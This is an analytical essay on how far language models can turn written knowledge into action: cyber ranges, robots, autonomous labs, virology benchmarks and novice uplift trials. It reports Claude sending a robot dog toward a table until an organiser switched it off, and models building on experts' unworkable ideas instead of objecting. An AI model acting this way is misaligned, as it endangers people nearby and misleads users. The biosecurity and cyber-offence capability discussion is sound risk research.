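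Existing experiments cover parts of the design. The Kalamang tests compared guessing with reading alone, and the video game experiments compared practice with and without advice. For software, *Hell or High Water* (2025) disguised the names of tools and their inputs so that an agent had to consult the documentation to learn what a tool did. Its designers were reasonably concerned that a model might otherwise rely on similar code from pretraining. A language model wrote the documentation, and the designers kept only versions that passed automatic checks. But they built the benchmark to study how agents recover from failures, not how much a manual helps.

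*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) instead gives agents badly documented tools in three environments. The agents observe what each tool does and use this to improve its documentation. The researchers report that this worked better than existing methods and used far fewer tokens. Practice can apparently supply some of what a manual leaves out, and the improved manual can then spare later readers that practice, as messages did for later players of the video games.

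### When the model has to find out for itself

The two Astra models did something similar in Zero Energy, where AISI told them only the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It ran the test without internet access, so the models had to remember what they needed from training, find it on the machines in the range, or work it out by trying things.

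Silver and Sutton would count this as learning from experience even though the model's parameters stay the same, because the results of each experiment remain in its context and change what it does next. A missing document may therefore be less of an obstacle in software than it was for the laser builders. But the Astra models had presumably read a great deal about computer security, so their success doesn't show that a model that had read nothing about it could have done the same.

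A human beginner might need years of practice to attempt such an attack. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours, which may have been the fastest run. So a model's lack of a body is little protection when it can practise inside a computer. It doesn't need manual skill or a practised eye there, and it can repeat a failed step far more often than a team that has to wait weeks for tumours to grow.

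Defenders can limit those repetitions. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm. The defenders can then cut off the attacker or change the system, so the attacker may get only one try at a step. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove that models can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

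## Can a model that has only read about the physical world act in it?

A language model can affect the physical world by directing a robot or sending commands to laboratory instruments. Since the machine makes the movements, how much the model can do with what it has read depends on what the machine can already do. Physical work also depends on things that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip. Physical mistakes can't be undone by restoring a saved copy, as they can in a simulated network, and a robot that drops an egg has to notice that it broke before it can respond.

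### What text conveys about touch and movement

People write a great deal about how things look and feel, so a model can learn that lemons are sour and sandpaper is rough. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can recover part of the structure of colour perception from text alone.

Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models given similar instructions. Some ratings were for qualities such as how emotionally exciting a word is. Others were for how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions of each part of the body. Someone might rate "knead" high for the hands and low for the mouth.

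The models agreed well with people about emotion and similar qualities, less well about the senses, and least about movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that language alone gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge", but suggested that a model might not need every human sense to develop concepts like ours. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), Ciaccio and Rinaldi welcomed such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

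Newer models still show the gap. When people list the properties of an abstract concept, they often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two such experiments with 21 models and found a large and consistent difference from people.

All this is only indirect evidence about action. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other ratings. The models may have already had some of the relevant information and failed to use it, or they may have only learned how people fill in such questionnaires. Better ratings also would not show that a model could perform a physical action, since someone who correctly says that people whisk with their hands may still lack the somatic tacit knowledge to do it.

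### Joining a language model to a robot

*Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* describes an influential explanation of how people follow new instructions, in which the brain reuses movements it has already practised. Engineers have built robots on a similar principle. They train the robot to make a set of movements and use a language model to choose among them.

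SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), is an early example. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might sensibly suggest a vacuum cleaner, but this is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. SayCan therefore scores each of the robot's skills by multiplying two probabilities:

score = p(skill is a useful next step | request) × p(skill will succeed | what the robot sees).

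The language model supplies the first probability, and a separate program trained on the robot's own attempts supplies the second. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the table" 0.3. If the robot is across the room from the sponge, its probability of success may be 0.05 for picking up the sponge and 0.9 for going to the table. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table first.

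Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable series of skills for 84% of requests and successfully completed 74%. What it had learned from text helped it plan, but it could use only skills that the engineers had already trained.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combined the two parts in a single model. The researchers started with a model that had learned from text and images on the web. They wrote each robot movement as a short string of numbers for how far to move and turn the arm and whether to close the gripper. They then trained the model to produce these strings the same way it produced words, using demonstrations that 13 robots had taken 17 months to collect.

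In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. It could also use facts missing from its robot demonstrations. For example, when asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. But the researchers reported that web training taught the robot no new movements, only how to use its existing ones on more objects and for more purposes.

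Later work suggests a similar division. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on household chores in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, along with data from other kinds of robots and from the web. The researchers then retrained the model without parts of this data. Without the web data, the robot did about as well at the chores overall but was worse at finding kinds of objects it had not encountered in training. Leaving out the data from other robots hurt its performance on the chores much more.

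This fits Pavese's account of practical knowledge, because the robot learns the parts of a task mainly from practice. Some of that practice can come from other robots, since π0.5 benefited from recordings of quite different ones. If such recordings become plentiful, the lack of practice may become less of an obstacle, but the improvement would come from the recordings rather than from more reading.

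### A robot dog and a beach ball

Most people who want to use a robot would buy one that can already walk, rather than train its movements themselves. They would then write a program to tell it where to go, so most of their work would be in text. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment on how much Claude helps with this work.

The organisers randomly divided eight Anthropic employees, none of whom was a robotics expert, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own ideas. Both teams began by steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and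 fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There was plenty of advice about this online, but some of it was wrong, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after believing a false claim. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured difference may understate Claude's benefit.

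Claude did not help with everything. The team without Claude wrote a working control program sooner, although the program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it showed live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, and some of it was a distraction. It also told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

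The members of each team worked together, so there were effectively two observations rather than eight. If Claude had no effect, the team that had it would still have done better about half the time. The size of the difference is some evidence that Claude helped, but one good programmer in a team of four might have produced it. The participants were also used to working with Claude daily, so the team that lost it may have done worse than people who had never relied on it. Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits.

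Ten months later, Anthropic published *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempted most of the programming tasks without human teammates. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model's times in the table are averages over three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
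|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Time for all five tasks compared | Did not finish | 264 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Before the first experiment, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in the models, because Anthropic had made no special effort to improve their robotics. The newer model may also have read more about this robot. Whatever the cause, these tasks resemble the software work in which models have improved quickly, because the model can tell fairly soon from the robot's response whether a program works.

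Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using the manufacturer's controller had learned, with some practice, to nudge the ball back by watching where it rolled and correcting their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software. If so, the failure may not last long. But Claude didn't have to make the robot walk, a harder problem that the manufacturer had already solved.

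### Laboratories that take written commands

Many laboratory machines are easier for a model to operate than a robot dog chasing a ball. A liquid-handling robot, for example, moves a measured amount of liquid from one container to another when a program sends the command. The model has to send the right commands, which are listed in the manufacturer's manual.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) introduced Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 in this way. A user describes a goal in ordinary English. A search program finds the relevant passages of the equipment's manual and puts them in GPT-4's context, so the model does not have to remember the manual from training. GPT-4 then writes commands for the machine, and if a command fails, it receives the error message. In one test, Coscientist used the wrong name for a command to a heating and shaking device, then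 looked it up in the manual and corrected it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the tests covered six tasks, including improving the conditions for a widely used family of chemical reactions. It also notes that the system was semi-autonomous, with people still moving sample plates between machines.

Models have since become better at writing such commands. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI agents on writing code for liquid-handling robots, and all of them did better than the median expert.

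In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that people order through software. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living ones. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to improve by reasoning alone. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a repeated cycle:

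1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out.
3. Software converted the accepted designs into instructions, and robots mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured how much protein they produced.
4. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes about them and designed more plates.

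They ran six rounds in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000 mixtures. The preprint gives the same total but also a figure of 29,527 for the six rounds. The cheapest mixture made the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 another group had recently reported, and yielded 27% more protein.

GPT-5 designed its first mixtures without experimental results or internet access. It also suggested several ingredients that the other group had found important, before anyone gave it that group's paper. This is fairly good evidence that the model had learned enough from text to suggest sensible things to try. It is much less clear how much of the final saving came from this knowledge. Automated laboratories that choose their own next experiment existed before anyone connected them to language models, and *The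 Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes several. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional search program, which might also have found a cheaper mixture in tens of thousands of tries.

Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got a computer, internet access and the other group's paper. But Ginkgo's staff had just improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into every mixture. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it difficult to say what caused the gains.

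Part of the 40% saving also seems to come from choices GPT-5 did not make. Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the other group's mixture. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, using about a sixth less extract and two fifths less DNA than the other group had. If GPT-5's cheapest mixture had needed the other group's amounts to get the same yield, the published figures imply that it would have cost about $530 per gram, a saving of 24%. The baseline of $698 per gram also comes from the other group's paper rather than a test in Ginkgo's laboratory, so differences between the laboratories may account for part of that 24%.

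Ginkgo's staff did more than prepare materials and move them on and off the machines, which Smith and colleagues describe as people's main role. Their own account shows that staff also wrote all the programs that controlled the robots in the experiments, while GPT-5 chose only what went into each mixture. Staff bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The $422 result came from test tubes that staff filled by hand, because the reaction works better in tubes than on the robots' plates.

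Early in the project, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% on some plates. GPT-5's notes included complaints about this. The staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed some that were coming out of solution or were hard to dispense accurately. The median spread then fell to 17%. The problem was detectable from the data, but its cause was in the liquids, and laboratory staff had to deal with it. OpenAI accepts that such work has "practical details that need experienced operators".

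Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, a mistake in converting units left every well with just two ingredients, and no protein formed. This count includes only designs that had passed the automatic check. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. Such checks matter more in a laboratory than in conversation, since a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

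Smith and colleagues tested one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made six of them in amounts that a standard test could detect. The preprint had not yet been peer reviewed, according to a Ginkgo press release that ManufacturingTomorrow republished.

### Do machines remove the need for trained hands?

Some researchers worry that automated laboratories will make dangerous work much easier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that such work has required years of training and unwritten knowledge of how to rescue a failing experiment, and that laboratories that accept commands from software may let people do it without either. If a machine does all the pipetting, the customer's and the model's lack of hands-on experience may not matter.

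Sceptics can reply that such laboratories are few, supervised and built for narrow tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* supports part of this case, arguing that a language model makes a laboratory easier to instruct but still depends on the engineering already there. A laboratory may have well-connected machines that can make only a few kinds of movement, or a dexterous robot that is hard to connect to a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise treats fully automated laboratory work as mostly in the future.

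The reply fits the Ginkgo experiment well. Forty-six of the preprint's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo, and they had built a procedure for one kind of reaction before GPT-5 designed anything. A group that bought the same robots would have to build that procedure itself or find people who could.

However, some of the work people did there seems much easier to automate than the rest. Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the robots' programs. Coscientist was already writing simpler ones in 2023, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that current models could do more of this programming. Preparing cell extract or finding out why an ingredient has gone cloudy would need better robots and sensors, or a person. The machines that replaced "golden hands" in copying DNA show that engineers can permanently remove the need for a skill, but those machines automated one routine stage that many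 laboratories wanted.

Even a well-automated laboratory mostly shifts the need for bench skills from the customer to the laboratory's staff. This could help someone who has a plan and money but lacks those skills, but it also means that someone at the laboratory receives the order and can ask what it is for. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the laboratory checks its customers and their orders, and a model's lack of physical experience does not improve those checks.

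## Do language models know what laboratory manuals leave out?

Ginkgo's robots could mix thousands of solutions, but when copies of the same mixture gave different results, people had to find out why. Manuals often don't help much with this, because they mostly describe what happens when a procedure works. A biologist whose cells keep dying usually shows them to a colleague who has seen the problem before. If a language model could take that colleague's place, a beginner might get much further with written instructions than the scientists who tried to build lasers from journal articles.

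### The Virology Capabilities Test

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of this kind of help in virology, built by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. People without expertise then tried to answer them by searching the web, and SecureBio discarded the questions they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

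Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The methods could help someone do harm as well as develop vaccines, but they are all standard, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

In the usual version, a question comes with four to ten statements, and the test taker must select all the correct ones. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six statements would get the question right about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

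Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model SecureBio tested in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%.

The experts' 22% does not mean that they give bad advice four times out of five. Suppose a question has six statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Their score is then

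score = q⁶, so q = score^(1/6).

An expert who scores 22% would be judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and a model that scores 61% about 92%. The model is still clearly better, but the scoring rule makes the difference look larger than it would in a conversation, where advice can be useful without being right in every detail.

The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and any one expert may disagree with them. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have learned from traces of many specialists' experience, scattered across papers, patents and online forums. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't show where a model learned something. If SecureBio is right, a group of experts would make a fairer comparison than a single expert. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a March 2025 grant of $37,000 to study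 how groups do on the test. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models do about as well as teams of top virologists.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now have this ability too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 questions without images in the July 2026 revision of the test. The best scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored at least 48%, and SecureBio reports that 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection AI cautions that such scores do not directly measure success in the laboratory or how much a model improves what its user can do there.

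### Protocols with a planted mistake

Another way to test troubleshooting is to put an error into a working protocol and ask what is wrong with it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of such tests. The first, LAB-Bench (2024), has multiple-choice questions on practical biology, including reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. Its ProtocolQA section uses protocols that contain errors. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA and experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, a harder test that also hides a mistake in each protocol, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%.

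For the newer ProtocolQA2, specialists change a detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model reads the protocol and the imagined result, and has to name the error that caused it without a list of answers to choose from. Across the tasks that LAB-Bench and LABBench2 share, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, such as finding the relevant file or paper.

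So a list of possible answers may have helped models look as good as experts on the older test. The Virology Capabilities Test usually provides a list of statements too. A person working in a laboratory has no such list, although a model helping her could write one.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) points out that the changes an expert thinks of making to a protocol may differ from those that occur in real laboratories. Tests with planted mistakes include only mistakes that someone thought of, while real experiments can also fail for reasons that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a physicist who knew the TEA laser only from its circuit diagram would probably not have thought of making a wire too long.

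### Novices with and without models

A model that answers a question correctly may still be hard for a beginner to use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of biology problems that people can work on at a computer ("in silico").

Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without language models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, each either with models or without them throughout. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the later part of the study, Claude Opus 4. People without models could search the web, but had to turn off its AI features. Participants had up to an hour and a half for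 a single virology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. This table shows their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, with other scores for comparison.

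| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1% |
| Virologists, on questions in their own field | 22.1% |
| Novices with web search and 2025 models | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 37.6% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The novices answered only 60 of the questions, so the comparisons are approximate. Chance could easily explain the difference of about six points between the assisted novices and the virologists. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and were not allowed to consult colleagues.

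The difference between novices with and without models is much too large to dismiss on these grounds, but SecureBio's choice of questions probably exaggerates it. SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and Zhang and colleagues then asked non-experts to search the web for answers to the rest. The result is good evidence that models help with problems on which ordinary searching fails, but not that they help as much with laboratory problems in general, many of which a beginner could solve by searching.

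The exception among the eight was a long virology design task, on which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone doing this task received the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore only had to read the right literature, not find it. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding and selecting information, and a person who already has the right document may gain less. However, the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result needs repeating.

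Some participants had evaluated language models before, which may have made them better at using the models than most beginners. The tasks did not require any laboratory work.

### What the factor of 4.16 means

The summary of the study describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate". This sounds as if accuracy rose from 5% to about 21%, which doesn't match the reported 17%. The explanation is that 4.16 is an odds ratio. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are

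odds = p / (1 − p).

The reported 5% is a rounded figure, so suppose that novices without models were right 4.7% of the time:

- Their odds were 0.047 / 0.953, or about 0.049.
- Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.205 for novices with models.
- Converting back to a probability gives 0.205 / 1.205, or about 17%.

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.6. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when both probabilities are small. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised them to 81%, about 1.6 times their starting accuracy.

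The estimate is also quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which means that, from the same starting point, accuracy with models could be anywhere from about 11% to 25%.

### Why novices did worse than their models

People using language models often scored lower than the models did alone. They scored 25.3% on a test of molecular biology, where the models scored 49.2%, and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, where the models scored 60.5%. On the virology test, a novice who pasted each question into o3 and copied its answer would probably have scored around 44%, well above the 27.7% that novices achieved. Newer models scored 55% to 61%, but the novices did not have access to them, so using those scores for comparison would exaggerate the gap.

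The novices could presumably have got most of the models' answers by asking, so they must have lost some of them in asking, reading or choosing. About 83% of those with models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Such caution is normally sensible, but someone who knows no biology may reject a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some of the gap may also have come from novices choosing models weaker than o3.

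Refusals by the models probably explain little of it. Nearly 90% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. However, the researchers inferred this from what people wrote about the tasks, and some may have had trouble they didn't mention.

On the test about human pathogens, however, the assisted novices did about as well as the average model. They did better than any model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. That result is less reliable because some participants had found the questions online.

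If people simply trust models too little, the gap could close quickly as they get used to them, and the 2025 scores would understate what novices can now do. But a novice in a laboratory has to do more than copy out a question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial, notes that benchmark questions use experts' technical terms and that a novice may not know what to ask. The novice also has to decide which details matter, which the virologist who wrote a test question has already done. If her cells are dying, she may describe the colour of the liquid but not mention that the incubator door was open all night.

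She may also be too sure of the answer she gets. Models reduced people's overconfidence but left much of it. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models.

### Can people put tacit knowledge into words?

Many people who assess the risk of biological weapons assume that tacit knowledge will stop a beginner who has only instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that this assumption creates a false sense of security. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

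1. The Norwegian bomber of 2011 carried out difficult chemistry without a teacher, and scientists have already documented how to produce infectious viruses. Written guidance can therefore take people further than the usual view of tacit knowledge suggests.
2. Technical projects like these depend on certain elements of success, and a language model can describe those elements in words.
3. In conversations with Brent and McKelvey, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus, which served as a test case for other viruses.
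4. Models can therefore already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and benchmarks should test whether they can help with each element of success.

The Virology Capabilities Test gives considerable support to the second step. Its questions were meant to require experience that is hard to look up, and models answer many of them correctly. Evidently, much of what virologists learn from years of failed experiments can be put into words, and models can often do so when asked.

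The fourth step requires someone to carry out the procedure, not just accurate guidance. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to judge whether the models were right, and their conversations did not test whether a beginner could ask the same questions or follow the answers. The conversations show that a model could state a procedure, but not that a person it instructed could complete one. The Norwegian's bomb doesn't provide that evidence either, because it involved no living organisms.

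Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks arguments of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she complains that analysts treat it as laboratory tips that someone could write down with better tools. She accepts that some of it is like this, but says people also have personal knowledge they are unaware of. A technician may do something essential to an experiment without noticing, and a colleague who works next to him for months may pick it up just as unknowingly. An organisation's habits and ways of reasoning can also affect whether experiments succeed.

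A technician can't tell anyone about a trick he doesn't know he uses, but an observer can sometimes notice it. Collins and the Glasgow physicists, for example, recorded their visitor's habit of greasing the thread behind his ear. How much of this knowledge remains undiscovered depends partly on how hard people look for it. Brent and McKelvey would probably expect people to find most of what matters, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably expect them to miss something essential.

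She also objects that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad, which Hindustan Times calls a paradox. Even correct instructions may need adapting to a new laboratory, and a novice won't know how.

This is a real problem, but the paradox is overstated. Patients benefit from doctors' advice that they could not have judged themselves, because the advice is usually right and they often notice if they don't get better. A novice could benefit from a model in the same way if its advice were good enough and her experiments showed her mistakes quickly. Both conditions are doubtful in virology. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with doctorates who used Anthropic's models wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, and wrote them faster, than colleagues who had only the internet. Yet every protocol written with the models' help had an error serious enough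 to make the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert suggested an unworkable idea, the model often developed it further instead of proposing an alternative. A novice is likely to suggest more unworkable ideas than an expert and less likely to recognise them.

### Touch, smell and photographs

Abi Olvera, who interviewed biologists for her essay *Tacit Knowledge*, gives more everyday examples of what instructions leave out. A protocol may tell a reader to pipette gently, which means drawing up and releasing a small amount of liquid without damaging what is in it. How gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the pipette, and experienced biologists judge it by the pressure of their thumb. They also learn to see when a solution is slightly too cloudy, and may smell that a culture is contaminated before they see anything wrong. Olvera compares this learning to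 an apprenticeship, in which people fail repeatedly in front of someone more experienced.

A reader who says they have worked with DNA commented below the essay that it was exaggerated. In their experience, handling most liquids takes only basic coordination and some knowledge of how a pipette works, and students learn in introductory courses to spot problems such as bubbles. An anonymous comment deserves less weight than interviews with several biologists. However, Olvera's most striking examples are unusually fragile molecules, so they may be poor evidence of how much skill a typical step takes. Even if most steps are easy, a project can still fail at the few hard ones.

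A defender of Brent and McKelvey could also reply that an apprentice's teacher does much of her work by looking and talking, which a model can also do. SecureBio says that a student can now describe a failed experiment, show a model an image of it and get advice comparable to a senior colleague's. If the description is incomplete, the model can ask for what is missing, such as another photograph or the temperature of the incubator. It can then suggest a change, and another once the student reports the result. Instructions that respond to results are much more useful than a fixed manual. They might have helped the people who copied the TEA laser's circuit diagram, since one photograph of their long wire could have been enough to reveal the problem.

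This reply works best for faults that a camera or an instrument can record. The Glasgow physicists judged the right amount of grease by looking at it, so a model might learn to do this from photographs. A model can't smell a culture, and a photograph won't show how hard someone pressed a plunger. Video might show some of the effects, and Olvera expects AI systems to use it to give people feedback on their technique, but the learner would still have to practise.

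The usual benchmarks test very little of this exchange. They give a model one complete description, often with a well-chosen picture, and ask for one answer. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had long conversations with models, and on most tests their answers improved over time, while the answers of people without models hardly changed. But the novices had no experiment to report on, so the study did not test whether a model can correct a mistake after a user reports what the mistake did to the cells.

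### What a troubleshooting score measures

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge help clarify the dispute. A written test can include a question only if someone can write down the answer, so most of what the Virology Capabilities Test measures is relational tacit knowledge, which manuals omit but experts can express when asked. This knowledge is valuable, and it includes the position of the capacitor in the TEA laser and many of the details missing from the papers that the cancer project tried to follow. Brent and McKelvey seem largely right on this part of the question.

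Questions with images may also test knowledge that experts can't put into words, because the answer has to state what is wrong in the picture, but nobody has to explain how a virologist can tell. A model that answers correctly may have acquired some of the virologist's ability to spot problems by eye. Reflection AI's results leave out the images, so they aren't evidence of this. Even with images, the test doesn't measure manual skill, the part of somatic tacit knowledge that Olvera's biologists have in their thumbs.

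The test measures collective tacit knowledge to a limited extent. Each answer reflects what several virologists consider a sensible conclusion or next step, so a model with a high score has learned to agree with the profession's judgement, much as models have learned unwritten rules of grammar. But the questions do not cover what one team has learned about working together or about its own building and equipment, which a model could have read only if someone had recorded it.

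AI Frontiers treats the score as a reasonable stand-in for useful ability in virology, and argues that extending this ability from a few hundred people to hundreds of millions would increase the risk of biological attack by orders of magnitude. This assumes that the score covers most of what makes a virologist capable. But a novice who uses a model to answer more questions correctly than a virologist (28% against 22%) may have no experience of the laboratory work that the virologist can do.

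A model that does well on the test is probably most like an expert on the telephone. Some of the people who built TEA lasers got help by telephone, but they were physicists who could describe their apparatus accurately and carry out instructions. Someone with a degree in biology who is moving into virology may need little more than that kind of help. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from models than people with no scientific background. A novice would need the same advice and a good deal of practice, and a written test can't show how much.

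## Do beginners with a language model do better at the laboratory bench?

To find out how much practice a novice still needs, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory and see what they can produce. Early studies of uplift tested only planning. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and the teams with a language model wrote plans about as workable as those of teams with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI set written tasks about biological threats to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that access to GPT-4 raised their scores slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

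People can write a good plan without being able to carry it out, so neither result is strong evidence about work at the bench. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large trial of bench work in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study for the tasks at home.

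There were five tasks:

1. Micropipetting: measure out tiny amounts of liquid accurately.
2. Cell culture: keep human cells alive and growing over several generations.
3. Molecular cloning: join supplied pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA.
4. Virus production: use cells to make a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself.
5. RNA quantification: measure how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

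The researchers call cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence, because anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence would have to do all three. They used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so no participant produced anything dangerous.

Participants knew what they had to produce but not how. The laboratory had everything they needed, but they had to work out which equipment to use and choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. Apart from safety training, staff gave no help. People could read online forums but not post in them, and Active Site blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

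The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the study. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. All participants, including those who would not get a model, first had four hours of training in using one.

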